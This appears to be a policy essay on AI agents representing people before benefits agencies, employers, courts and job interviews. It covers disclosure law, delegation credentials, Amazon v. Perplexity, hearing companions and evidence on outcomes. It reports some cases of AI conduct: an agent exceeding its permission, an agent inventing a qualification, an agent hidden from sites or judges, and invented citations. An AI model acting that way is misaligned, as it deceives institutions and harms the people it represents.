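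Compensation may come too late to pay the rent for the worker who missed her deadline. She most needs the agency to accept her late request. If the agent kept a record of the letter's arrival, her instruction to appeal and its own miscalculation, that record could help her show that she had tried to act in time. A duty on the company to hand over the record within a day or two could help her more than a generous insurance policy.

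## Identification: what the institution must be told and may refuse

Social Security needs to know what it is dealing with before it can rely on anything an AI agent sends. A clerk might want to know whether the caller is an AI system, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists these as separate facts that anyone dealing with an agent should be able to verify.

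An agent may prove one fact about itself or its authority without proving the others. A caller that says it is an AI assistant may well be telling the truth, but a fraudster's assistant could say the same. If it recites the worker's Social Security number and date of birth, the clerk learns only that it has her details, as CallBot had for tens of thousands of veterans. Her password proves a little more, but software can pass a login check even if the account holder never authorised that particular transaction, as SpruceID's *When an AI Agent Acts on Behalf of a Resident* points out. A signed letter might set out exactly what her agent may do, but a different system could be presenting it.

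### When an AI system must identify itself

Disclosure laws mostly deal with whether the caller is an AI system. The broadest, Article 50 of the EU AI Act, requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm COBALT notes that amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed other parts of the Act but not this one.

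*Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the guidelines cover AI agents. An agent must clearly disclose that it is AI at the first contact and answer honestly if asked. "I am a digital assistant" is too vague, and a notice in the terms of use does not count. No notice is needed if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines exclude automation that uses no AI, so a plain dialler like CallBot would probably not have to give notice.

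An AI agent that telephones a benefits office in Lyon or emails a personnel manager in Munich should identify itself as AI, because the person it contacts may not know. Article 50 of the EU AI Act protects people who interact with an AI system, whether or not they chose to use it. The draft guidelines on the article required disclosure to third parties as well as to the user, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that the final version has specific wording on AI agents.

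That duty falls on the company that provides the agent, not on the private person who sends it. The Act's separate duties for people who use AI systems do not cover purely personal, non-professional activity. There is also a large gap for online filing, because an agent that submits a form to a website with no human receiving it is probably not interacting directly with a person.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text, sound and images so that software can detect them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to a European Commission press release (2026). An agency that found such a mark in an appeal would know that AI had produced some of the text, but not whether the claimant had read it.

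The United States has no general federal equivalent, and the main state laws on bots were written for a different situation.

| Law | Who must disclose, and when | Does it cover an AI agent contacting an agency or employer for a private person? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider, at the first contact with a person, unless it is obvious | Yes, if a human deals with the agent; probably not if only a website does |
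| California's bot law (2018) | Anyone who would otherwise use an online bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote | No, for a benefits claim or workplace complaint |
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (2024, amended 2025) | Businesses dealing with consumers, if a consumer clearly asks; licensed professionals, at the start of high-risk dealings | No, because the private person is not supplying a consumer |
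| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | Anyone using a chatbot in trade with consumers, if a reasonable consumer might think it was human | No, because the agency or employer is not the consumer |

The state laws protect members of the public from businesses and political campaigns that use bots, but here a member of the public uses the bot and the person who might be misled works for an institution. It is still a crime to knowingly make a material false statement to a US federal agency, so the worker would take a serious risk if she told her agent to pretend to be her. An agency could also adopt its own disclosure rule, which would be simpler than waiting for a new statute.

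### How a delegation credential works

A delegation credential is a verifiable digital record of whom an AI agent acts for and what it may do. South and colleagues propose building one from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or give a calendar application access to an airline itinerary without handing over a password.

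A credential for the worker would take four steps:

1. She proves who she is to an identity provider, a service that other organisations trust to check identities.
2. She registers her AI agent with the provider. The agent receives its own identifier, which may come with information about its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token, a digital document that refers to both her identity record and the agent's. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where an institution can check whether she has withdrawn it.
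4. The agent presents the token. The institution checks the signature, the agent's identity, the limits and the current status before it accepts the act.

Many programs already send websites a short label, called a user-agent string, that describes the program. An AI company could add the user's name and permissions to this label, but South and colleagues consider this insufficient because the website could not verify the information. A digital signature lets the institution detect a forged or altered permission.

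The worker would probably describe the limits she sets for the agent in ordinary language, which is often ambiguous. South and colleagues suggest that an AI system translate her words into precise rules about which files and services the agent may use, and that she check the result. This works well for "read my hearing file but not my tax records", but much less well for "explain my case but don't argue it", because explaining and arguing use the same file. The law on representation often depends on distinctions like the one between explaining and arguing.

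An agent may also pass work to another agent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that use cryptography to stop the second agent from receiving wider permissions than the first. It also describes VERA, a system in which an agent that several people share keeps its access while at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. If the worker and her nephew had both authorised the same agent, he could withdraw his permission without cancelling hers.

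Because an agent's authority may have ended since it was last checked, the protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) checks it each time someone relies on it, then issues a credential that works only once. The protocol uses the same record of authority for human delegates and AI agents, which might suit an agency that already keeps a list of human representatives.

In a related safeguard for payments, Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties the user's signed approval to the contents of a particular transaction. A benefits agency could do the same with documents, so that the worker's approval covered only the exact text she had seen. If the agent later added a paragraph, it would need her approval again.

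Guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for US federal agencies, grade separately how well a service checks a person's identity and how secure the login is. Neither grade shows whether the account holder authorised an AI agent. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing standards to these agents.

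SpruceID reports that the NIST work is still at the standards and architecture stage and that no government runs such a system at scale. The company sells digital identity systems to governments, so it has a commercial reason to encourage them to build one, but little reason to understate what they have already built.

### Checking the agent in the disability appeal

Social Security does not currently accept delegation credentials from AI agents. If it did, the worker could sign in through Login.gov or ID.me, the identity services its website already uses. She might then allow her agent, until 30 June, to request a hearing, ask for dates and fetch a copy of her file.

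On Monday, the agent submits a hearing request that she has approved. The agency checks the credential and her approval of the document, records that the agent filed it for her, and sends her a receipt. On Wednesday, a judge suggests a later start date for her disability, and the agent tries to accept. Her permission does not cover this, so the agency rejects the acceptance and contacts her directly. On Thursday, she withdraws the permission. The agent's next request fails if the agency checks the permission's status again rather than relying on Monday's result.

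Telephone calls are harder because an agent cannot usefully read a digital signature aloud to a clerk. The agency could let the agent present the credential online first, then give it a short code to use on the call. The clerk would still have to keep the conversation within what the worker has permitted.

Even a perfect check would leave some important risks. A relative who knew the worker's password and could receive her security codes could issue a valid-looking credential in her name. The credential would not show that she understood what she had permitted, or that the facts in her appeal were true. Under current appointment rules, it would at most identify a messenger she had sent.

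Some claimants cannot pass an online identity check, for instance because their documents have expired. They would need a way to set up a permission at a field office or by post. Otherwise, the system would exclude some of the people who most need help with forms.

### A register of AI agents

The agency can learn from the credential who gave the agent permission, but not who is responsible for its mistakes. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted its authority had the right to do so.

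Blycha and colleagues' November 2026 proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would register each AI system and link it to at least one identified legal person. Machine-readable legal documents would set the system's limits, and software would compare each act with those documents and with the law in force at the time. Blycha and colleagues want an independent legal registry and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

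A registry would help Social Security as well as injured users looking for someone to sue. The agency could contact the responsible company as soon as it noticed a repeated fault, and could suspend one product without blocking every AI agent. Neither benefit requires the more ambitious part of the proposal, the automatic legal check of each act. That check would be hard to apply to disability appeals because the parties often disagree about what the law requires. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions.

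Admitting only registered agents could also favour large companies. A company could register one product for millions of customers, while someone running a free model on their own computer might have to register it themselves and accept legal responsibility for it. A public registry would need to make individual registration cheap and simple. A claimant should not lose an appeal because the company behind her agent forgot to renew its registration.

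### The privacy objection

The simplest way to identify an AI agent's user would be to send her name and identity number with every request. SpruceID warns that this would turn each contact with government into a "surveillance event". A log might show that she asked about disability benefits in March, food assistance in April and a professional licence in May. Each agency may have a good reason to keep its own record, but anyone who combined the records would learn a great deal about her life.

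The identity provider could also build such a history. South and colleagues acknowledge that under OpenID Connect, the provider handles every login and can therefore track an agent across services. If one technology company provided both the worker's identity service and her AI agent, it might know more about her dealings with government than any single agency did.

Selective disclosure reduces the risk by letting an agent reveal only the facts needed for a particular request. A pairwise identifier also helps, by giving the worker a different code at each agency so that the agencies cannot easily match their records. She can also hold separate credentials for separate purposes, so that an agent helping with her benefits could not use the same permission to contact her employer. For some requests she does not need to identify herself; Social Security, for example, gives blank forms to anyone.

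These methods protect her less when the agency has to open her file, because Social Security must then know who she is and keep some record in case someone later disputes what happened. Selective disclosure can still stop the agency from learning about her dealings with the housing office.

If the agency asks the identity provider each time whether the worker's permission is still valid, the provider learns when and where she used her agent. The agency could instead download a list of withdrawn permissions and check it privately, but the list might be a day old. That delay seems acceptable for a request to see a hearing date, but an immediate check is probably worth the loss of privacy before medical records are released.

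None of this hides anything from the company that runs her agent, so a duty of confidentiality on that company would protect her more than a sophisticated credential would.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website's owner may not want an agent there even after the agent has proved who it is, whom it acts for and what it may do. The most important American case on this conflict is about shopping.

In 2025, Perplexity, an AI company, released Comet, a web browser with an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive beforehand that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have identified the Assistant and let Amazon block it.

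Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026, the trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop the Assistant from accessing customers' Amazon accounts. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, she distinguished the customers' consent, which the Assistant had, from Amazon's authorisation, which it did not.

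A federal appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's own servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep the Assistant out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

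This ruling is a narrow victory for users of AI agents. The court found only that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers, and it sent the case back to the trial court. It did not decide that a customer's permission overrides the website owner's refusal. Judge Smith left open other claims against Perplexity and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The result might differ for an agent that runs in its maker's data centre and contacts the website from there.

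In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling. In a comment on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. He thinks website owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic but expects them to claim more than they need. Both concerns seem right to me. A shop should be able to keep out software that overloads its site, but without making customers read every site's terms to find out whether their browser is allowed.

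The dispute also shows a weakness in disclosure rules. If a website blocks every agent that identifies itself, the only agents that might get in are those that hide what they are. A benefits agency that wants AI agents to identify themselves should therefore promise that a claimant will not lose anything merely because her agent did so.

### When a public body may refuse

Amazon may generally choose how customers use its store. Social Security has less freedom because it administers a legal right to benefits and the worker cannot take her claim elsewhere. But that right does not entitle her to use whatever helper or software she likes. No court in the United States or Britain appears to have decided when a public body may turn away an AI agent that a claimant has authorised.

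American courts would probably start with due process, the constitutional requirement of fair procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which also concerned Social Security disability benefits, the Supreme Court weighed three things: what the person stood to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. The worker could argue that she might miss important evidence without her agent. The agency could reply that she can still telephone, write or appoint her nephew, and it would have a strong case if those alternatives worked for her. The man in *Mathews* was already receiving benefits, so her position as an applicant may be somewhat weaker.

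Disability law could help her more. US federal agencies must give disabled people meaningful access to their programmes, a duty similar to the British one on reasonable adjustments. An agency could often meet the US duty without taking calls from a claimant's AI agent, for instance by corresponding in writing, but it should at least consider why she asked.

The patent office refuses accounts to AI systems. Social Security tells people on its website not to create an account for someone else, even with that person's written permission. This rule clearly affects the worker's nephew. It is less clear whether it applies to an AI agent using the worker's own account, because under Judge Smith's reasoning the worker would be the one using it. The agency could settle the matter with explicit terms, though it would need to avoid excluding screen readers and other software that disabled people rely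 on.

I think an agency should be able to refuse an agent if it cannot verify the agent's permission, or if the claimant has to perform the act herself. It should also be able to slow down or block an agent that floods its telephone lines. It has much less reason to reject an authorised request for a hearing date just because software sent it, because it would accept the same request from the claimant through an online form, which is also software.

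A private employer can usually decline to negotiate pay with an employee's AI agent, but it has less freedom when the message concerns a legal right. Guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lets a relative, friend or other representative ask for a disability accommodation on an employee's behalf. An employer that received such a request from an AI agent could ask the employee to confirm it. Deleting the request would be a legal risk, because the employer may have learned of the disability from it, whatever the agent's legal status.

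Even when an institution may refuse an agent, it should do so in a way that protects the person the agent represents. If Social Security rejects the worker's agent, it should tell her as well as the agent, because the agent might not pass the message on. It should also protect her deadline. If the agent files her appeal on day 58 of the 60 she has, and Social Security rejects the agent's credential on day 63, she could lose her right to a hearing over a technical fault, even though Social Security had known since day 58 that someone was trying to appeal for her. A fair rule would give her a short time to confirm the appeal herself and, if she did, treat it as filed on day 58.

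## Presence: whether a human being must speak at hearings and workplace meetings

After the warehouse worker files her appeal, she has to attend a hearing and answer a judge's questions about her back. Her nephew could sit beside her and argue the case. An AI agent could supply most of his arguments, so it could largely replace him unless it also matters that another person is there with her.

There is some evidence that being accompanied at a hearing matters. In 2015 the American sociologist Rebecca Sandefur reanalysed studies of lawyers in civil courts and concluded that they helped clients less through deep knowledge of the law than by handling routine procedure and getting courts to follow their own rules. A judge may take more care when somebody in the room would notice a skipped step. An AI system might notice it too, but to have the same effect on the judge, the judge would have to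 know it was listening and expect it to act.

### An avatar and an earpiece

On 26 March 2025, Jerome Dewald, 74, argued his own appeal in New York in a dispute with a former employer. According to DT Next, the court had let him accompany his argument with a recorded video. When the video showed a youthful man, Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was Dewald's lawyer, and Dewald replied that he had generated the man with AI. She told him he should have said so when he applied to use the video, ordered it off and let him continue in person.

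According to Neumeister's *A man who used an AI avatar in court* (2025), Dewald hoped to avoid his usual mumbling and stumbling. He first tried to make an avatar that looked like himself but ran out of time. In his apology, quoted in eWeek's *Man Chastised By Angry Judge for Using AI Avatar in Appeals Case*, he accepted that "proper disclosure and transparency must always take precedence".

The judge complained that Dewald had misled her, so the episode doesn't settle whether a court would accept an avatar it knew about. Arizona's Supreme Court had begun using two avatars that month to summarise rulings for the public. But nobody needs to question a summary, whereas appeal judges hear oral argument largely to ask questions, which a recording can't answer. A modern interactive avatar could answer them, but it would then be arguing Dewald's case, which only he or a lawyer may do in that court.

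DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", planned to help a defendant in California contest a speeding ticket on 22 February 2023. The defendant would wear smart glasses that recorded the hearing, while a small speaker dictated AI-generated responses into the defendant's ear. Smithsonian magazine's *The First ‘A.I. Lawyer’ Will Help Defendants Fight Speeding Tickets* (2023) reports that Joshua Browder, the chief executive, kept the defendant and the court secret because he feared that the judge would block the plan. He dropped it after several state bars sent threatening letters. KUOW's *A robot was scheduled to argue in court* reports him saying that one letter mentioned prosecution and prison. Recording the hearing was also an obstacle, since federal courts and many state courts ban audio recording of live proceedings.

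In England, a McKenzie friend may quietly prompt a litigant in court. The judge can see the friend, ask who they are and tell them to stop, but can't do any of this when the prompts come through an earpiece the judge doesn't know about.

A driver who contests a ticket may also have to give evidence. If the judge asks how fast she was going, the court needs to hear what she remembers, and a prompted answer would be whatever the system selected as most helpful. A court could reasonably permit an earpiece while a litigant argues about the law and require her to take it out before she testifies. The warehouse worker's hearing would need the same rule, because many of the questions would be about what she can lift and how long she can stand.

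### When the voice is artificial but the words are the speaker's own

In July 2024, Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress whose illness had damaged her speech, used an AI copy of her earlier voice to address the House of Representatives. She chose the words that the software spoke, so it was only an instrument, and a court has no good reason to treat such a system like Dewald's avatar or Browder's earpiece.

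Courts have long accepted communication aids for disabled people. In England and Wales, a criminal court can let a disabled witness use a device that helps them understand questions or communicate answers. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, state courts must provide communication aids where necessary and give primary consideration to the aid the disabled person requests. Dewald might have had a reasonable case for a synthetic voice if he had explained his difficulty with speaking and asked for one.

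When a communication aid also predicts the user's words, it is harder to tell whose words they are. Suppose a claimant who can barely move her hands enters "back", "morning" and "bad", then selects the software's suggestion, "My back is worst in the mornings and I can't stand for more than ten minutes". She supplied the first half of the sentence, but the software added the ten-minute limit, which could decide a disability claim.

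Facilitated communication, a discredited method in which a helper supported a disabled person's hand or arm as they typed, shows how helping someone communicate can go wrong. In experiments in the early 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures. The typed answers generally named what the helper had seen, though many helpers believed they were adding nothing.

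A judge could test an AI speech aid by asking the witness about something the software could not know. It would be simpler to switch off whole-sentence suggestions while the witness gives evidence, or to keep a log of what she entered herself. Some people would need far longer to answer without suggestions, so the court would have to allow them more time.

### The companion at a British disciplinary hearing

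The *Employment Relations Act 1999, Section 10* (1999) requires employers in Great Britain to let a worker bring another person to a disciplinary or grievance hearing. The right applies when the employer requires or invites the worker to attend and the worker reasonably asks for a companion. A hearing counts as disciplinary if it could lead to a formal warning or other action against the worker, even if dismissal is not at stake. Workers have this right from their first day of work.

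The worker chooses the companion, who must be an official employed by a union, another union official whom the union has certified as experienced or trained in the role, or another of the employer's workers. A union representative can decline the role, according to *Right to be accompanied*, a guide from the TUC, Britain's federation of unions. If the companion is unavailable, the worker can propose another reasonable time within five working days.

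At the hearing, the companion may put the worker's case, sum it up, respond to what others say and confer with the worker. But the employer need not let the companion answer questions for the worker, and may insist on hearing from the worker directly, much as a court would.

An employer that breaks these rules owes at most two weeks' pay, and the right to a companion arises only if the worker asks for one. Leonardo Wolfe, head sommelier at a London restaurant for a month, said the two owners spoke to him after a shift without explaining why and dismissed him at the end of the conversation. He knew about the right but realised too late that it might apply. In *Wolfe v Taka Mayfair Limited* (2026), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the right never arose because he had not asked for a companion.

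An AI system could have suggested a sentence for Wolfe to say as soon as the conversation turned serious. Judge Auerbach noted an argument that a worker could ask for a companion during such a meeting and have it adjourned, but he did not need to decide the point. Wolfe objected that asking as a precaution can annoy an employer, which an AI system can do little to prevent.

The right does not extend to informal conversations or investigatory meetings. In August 2026, a coroner criticised the Treasury over an informal meeting with Chloe Moffat, a personal assistant, who died by suicide the next day. She had asked whether she could lose her job over allegations she denied, and had received an ambiguous answer, although the most likely penalty was a written warning. The coroner said the Treasury should have told Moffat of her right under departmental policy to be accompanied, and of any likely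 penalty (Dunton, 2026, *Coroner sounds alarm on civil service disciplinary procedures after PA’s death*). Dunton reports no finding that a companion would have prevented her death, but a companion could at least have pressed for a clear answer when she was too shocked to do so.

Some members of the House of Lords wanted to let workers choose from a wider group of companions. Lord Palmer said the present rule left 77.7 per cent of workers alone or with an unsuitable companion, according to Hansard's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025). That figure seems to be the share of workers who don't belong to a union, so it would include many who could bring a capable colleague. The Lords voted to add certified professional companions, but the Commons rejected the change by 327 votes to 164, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Employment Rights Bill*. The government promised a review instead. Baroness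 Fox, who had proposed letting workers bring anyone they liked, welcomed the review, according to Hansard. The law firm HSF Kramer expects it to end in early January 2027.

### Weingarten and the free lunches

The American right applies at an earlier stage. In June 1972, a store manager and a security specialist questioned Leura Collins, who worked at the shop's food counter. She had reportedly paid $1 for a $2.98 box of chicken. She asked several times for a union representative, but the manager refused. She said she had bought a dollar's worth of chicken and used a large box because the small ones had run out. The specialist checked her story and apologised.

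Collins then burst into tears and said that the only thing she had ever taken without paying was her free lunch. The two men began questioning her again and calculated that she owed about $160. Most or all of her department, including its manager, took free lunches, and head office was not sure any rule forbade it. A union steward who knew the shop could probably have told the two men this straight away.

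In *NLRB v. Weingarten, Inc.* (1975), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that an employer had broken federal labour law by refusing Leura Collins's requests for a union representative at an investigatory interview. Justice Brennan wrote that an employee alone may be "too fearful or inarticulate" to describe what happened accurately, or may not know which mitigating facts to mention. He added that the representative also protects other employees by watching for unjust punishment, and that the representative's presence shows them they could get the same help.

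An employee may have a representative at an interview only if they ask for one and reasonably expect that the interview could lead to discipline. The employer can refuse the request and decide the matter without an interview. If it holds the interview with the representative present, it may still insist on hearing the employee's own account.

Only workers represented by a union currently have this right to a representative, according to *Weingarten Rights*, a guide from the NLRB, which enforces labor law for most private employers. The agency's board extended the right to non-union workers in 2000 but reversed that in 2004. The representative can be a union officer or agent, or a fellow employee, but not a private lawyer or relative with no link to the union. Representatives may give advice, ask for clearer questions and object to bullying, but may not tell the employee what to say.

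### Could an AI system be the companion?

The wording of section 10 excludes AI systems. A companion must be a "person" who is either a union official or one of the employer's workers, and the Act defines a worker as an individual. An employer could not make an AI agent a worker by calling it a "digital colleague". A union could not make its chatbot eligible by certifying it as trained, because unions can certify only their officials.

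The American rule is a little less explicit but reaches the same result. An AI system is not a fellow employee, and the rule already excludes human outsiders, who would be far easier to question. If a union tried to appoint an AI system as its agent, the employer would object that the National Labor Relations Act refers to representatives as individuals or labour organisations, and the employer would very likely win.

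By December 2026, no British tribunal or American labour board appears to have considered an AI companion in a decision, and no union seems to have published a position on one. Acas, the public body that writes Britain's code of practice on workplace discipline, is revising the code, and its consultation asked whether the code or other Acas guidance should address AI (Acas, 2026). Employers' lawyers have shown more interest in long AI-written grievances, the subject of BCLP's *The New ACAS Code* (2026), than in AI companions.

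An AI system could still do part of the steward's job by helping an inarticulate worker prepare an account and reminding her of mitigating facts. If a union ran the system and kept records of past cases, it might be better than any steward at noticing that the employer had never punished anyone else for taking a free lunch.

A chatbot would do less for solidarity. A colleague who accompanies a worker takes a risk, which is why the 1999 Act also protects companions from retaliation, and the manager can see that somebody else in the warehouse cares enough to come. A chatbot takes no such risk, and the manager can't tell from its presence what other staff think.

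That is a good reason to keep the statutory role for people, but a poor one for refusing AI help to a worker who has no union and can't find a willing colleague, since she would otherwise attend alone. Her employer may let her use an AI system, though it has no duty to. If she is disabled, the employer may have to permit some kinds of help. Acas' draft *Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures* gives support workers and interpreters as examples of people an employer may need to admit in addition to the companion. Live captions or a speech aid could meet a similar need.

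### Before, during and after the meeting

A worker can use AI for a good deal of the work without giving it any role in the meeting.

| Stage | What she can do with an AI system | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Check the employer's policy, build a timeline, practise answers, draft a request for a companion | In the US, the employee must make the request; even a union can't make it for her |
| During | Read from notes, or ask for a break and consult the system | The employer can refuse live listening or prompting, and she answers questions herself |
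| After | Compare the minutes with her own notes, draft an appeal | She checks the facts before sending anything |

The US limit on requests is hard to apply when an AI agent sends the request. If an employee reads a draft and tells her agent to send it, the request is hers. But if the agent sees a meeting in her calendar and writes to the manager without telling her, the employer could argue she never asked.

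An AI notetaker usually has to record the meeting or transcribe it as people speak. In Britain, the Employment Appeal Tribunal said in *Phoenix House v Stockman* that failing to disclose an intention to record will generally be misconduct, though its seriousness depends on the circumstances. A tribunal may still admit a secret recording as evidence. US federal law lets people record conversations they take part in, but California and roughly ten other states generally require everyone's consent to record a private one. The safest course in either country is to ask for consent to record and to propose that both sides keep a copy.

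A disciplinary file may contain colleagues' witness statements, customers' details or someone's medical history. HSF Kramer warns that uploading such documents to a public AI tool could breach confidentiality and data protection law, which might itself be a disciplinary matter. A worker accused of lateness could then face a more serious allegation. She can reduce the risk by removing names, describing the documents in general terms or using a tool that her employer or union has approved.

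### Job applications and interviews

Neither section 10 nor *Weingarten* gives a job applicant the right to bring anyone to an interview. When a worker presents a defence, a companion can help the employer establish what happened. At a job interview, the employer mainly wants to know what the candidate can do, so help with the answers can defeat the purpose.

Applications are different because people have always had help with them. An AI agent that finds vacancies, fills in forms and sends a CV is a messenger as long as the candidate supplied the facts. But an agent applying for 300 warehouse jobs overnight may have to state whether she has a forklift licence. If she never told it, it might infer from her experience that she does. If that is false and an employer finds out, it may withdraw its offer or dismiss her, and she may not know that her agent gave the answer.

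In its job advertisements, the British civil service sensibly allows applicants to use AI for support but requires their examples to be true and to come from their own experience. It may withdraw an application that presents experience invented by AI as the applicant's own.

Live interviews have caused more conflict. Chungin Lee, a student at Columbia University, built Interview Coder, a program that showed candidates answers to technical questions during a video call without the interviewer seeing it. Like DoNotPay's earpiece, it prompted the speaker live, but on a screen. Columbia suspended Lee in 2025, and he then founded Cluely, which sold similar live prompts.

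Employers have responded differently. Google's chief executive said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one interview round in person. Anthropic at first asked applicants not to use AI. That July, it changed its policy to let them polish their applications with AI, but not use it in live interviews unless told they could. Meta began testing coding interviews in which candidates openly work with an AI assistant.

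Meta's approach makes sense for a programmer who will use AI every day, because the employer needs to see whether the candidate notices the assistant's mistakes. It would make less sense for a care worker who has to calm a frightened patient. If the candidate only reads out an AI system's answers, the employer learns about a product it could buy itself rather than about the candidate.

Many employers also use AI to screen applications or conduct first interviews, so their objections to candidates using AI agents can look one-sided. A candidate interviewed by software may fairly ask why she can't send software in return. The employer will be hiring her and not her agent, but that reason is less convincing when nobody from the company attends the interview. No official guidance in Britain or the United States appears to address whether an employer must accept an application from a candidate's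 AI agent, let alone allow the agent to interview for her.

Disabled candidates have a stronger claim to help. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant with Asperger's syndrome had asked to give short written answers instead of taking a multiple-choice test of judgment. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a ruling that the employer had discriminated against her by refusing. Written answers would still have tested her own judgment, without her disability distorting the result. By the same reasoning, an employer should normally let a candidate who can't speak clearly use an AI voice and have extra time to type. It could still refuse a system that decides what she says, unless working with one is part of the job.

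## Results: whether AI help improves outcomes and what it costs institutions

The case for giving AI agents larger roles depends heavily on whether people do better with their help. Good results would not persuade those who think only a human being can hold a role. But people who want a lawyer to answer for an AI system and people who would let it help without one disagree mostly about facts. The cost of a lawyer would be hard to justify if claimants won as often with an unsupervised AI helper as with a supervised one, but it would be worth paying if the unsupervised helper led thousands of people into hopeless claims.

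Nobody appears to have made that comparison. The most useful evidence so far comes from research on human advocates who are not lawyers, a few tests of AI tools, and the sharp rise since 2022 in federal lawsuits that Americans file without a lawyer.

### Human advocates who are not lawyers

In the 1980s, Hazel and Yvette Genn studied British tribunals for social security, immigration, employment and mental health cases. They reviewed hundreds of case files, watched hundreds of hearings and interviewed the people involved. *Studies on Obtaining Legal Advice from Certified People Who Are Not Lawyers*, a summary by the Denver institute IAALS, reports that lay specialists did as well as lawyers or better in all but the employment tribunals, where lawyers helped more.

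Richard Moorhead, Avrom Sherr and Alan Paterson later compared solicitors with non-lawyers at non-profit advice agencies in England and Wales. Experienced practitioners graded closed files from both groups and failed about a quarter of each. But the non-lawyers were six times as likely to do work rated excellent, and they got better results for their clients. Their work also cost about twice as much.

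American research has reached similar conclusions. In *Legal Advocacy*, Kritzer compared lawyers and non-lawyers in unemployment, Social Security disability and state tax appeals, and in workplace grievance arbitrations. He found that non-lawyers could be effective, sometimes more so than many lawyers. The Administrative Conference of the United States had reached a similar view of qualified non-lawyers in 1986, as Widman recounts in *Nonlawyer Assistance and Representation* (2024).

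Most of the people the Genns interviewed thought specialisation and experience mattered more than a law degree. *Trial and Error* (2017), which used data from more than 5,000 unemployment appeal hearings, found that non-lawyers who represented employers learned almost entirely by doing the work, and that judges played a large part in what they learned.

An AI system starts with far more legal knowledge than a new lay advocate, but it may get much less of this feedback. A general-purpose agent that helps with one disability appeal might never receive the decision. A company that handled only disability appeals could collect the decisions, see which evidence persuaded judges and correct its system. The research on human advocates therefore supports specialised AI tools more than general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT.

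This evidence is also weakened by the fact that advocates choose their cases and clients choose their advocates. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* avoided this problem by randomly choosing which people with unemployment appeals were offered a law school clinic's help. The clinic was well respected, but its offer made no clear difference to how often people won, and it delayed their decisions. Many people who did not get the offer found a representative elsewhere, so the trial is better evidence about the value of one extra offer than about the effect of going to a hearing alone. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that good help produces better outcomes.

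### Tests of AI help

*Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) is a review of the British evidence, written for the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research. It found 45 AI tools in use or development in civil, family and administrative justice, only a few of which had published evaluations. No study had measured outcomes for people whose cases an AI system had helped to sort, advise on or decide.

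Evaluators have mostly asked staff how much time AI saved them. Academics often test specialised tools rather than the general chatbots that the public uses. Few researchers have asked whether people who dealt with an AI system felt heard. Government departments and vendors usually evaluate their own products.

Caddy is a British tool that drafts answers for charity advisers. Advisers who had it were more than one and a half times as likely as others to report that they had resolved the client's problem. This evidence is promising but limited, because the advisers were judging their own work and the government team behind Caddy has not published its full method.

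Two North American legal chatbots relied heavily on human checking. Beagle+, which gives people in British Columbia legal information, answered about 70 per cent of 42 difficult questions correctly before its launch. Its developers kept correcting its instructions and sources, and later reported more than 99 per cent accuracy across 5,300 conversations that lawyers had reviewed. Alaska's court system built a chatbot for people dealing with a dead relative's estate and wanted it to make no mistakes. The team could not keep up with checking its answers to 91 test questions, so they cut the test to 16. Lawyers can evidently improve a chatbot a great deal without approving each answer before a user sees it, but paying them adds to the cost of the service.

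The strongest experiment in the review tested law students instead of claimants. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 137 students to complete six legal tasks using a specialised legal AI tool, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Both tools made the students much more productive on five of the tasks and improved the quality of their work on at least four. The weakest students gained the most, which is encouraging for people with no legal training, although even weak law students have some. The students using o1-preview sometimes cited invented cases. That model dates from 2024, so the trial probably understates what late-2026 systems can do.

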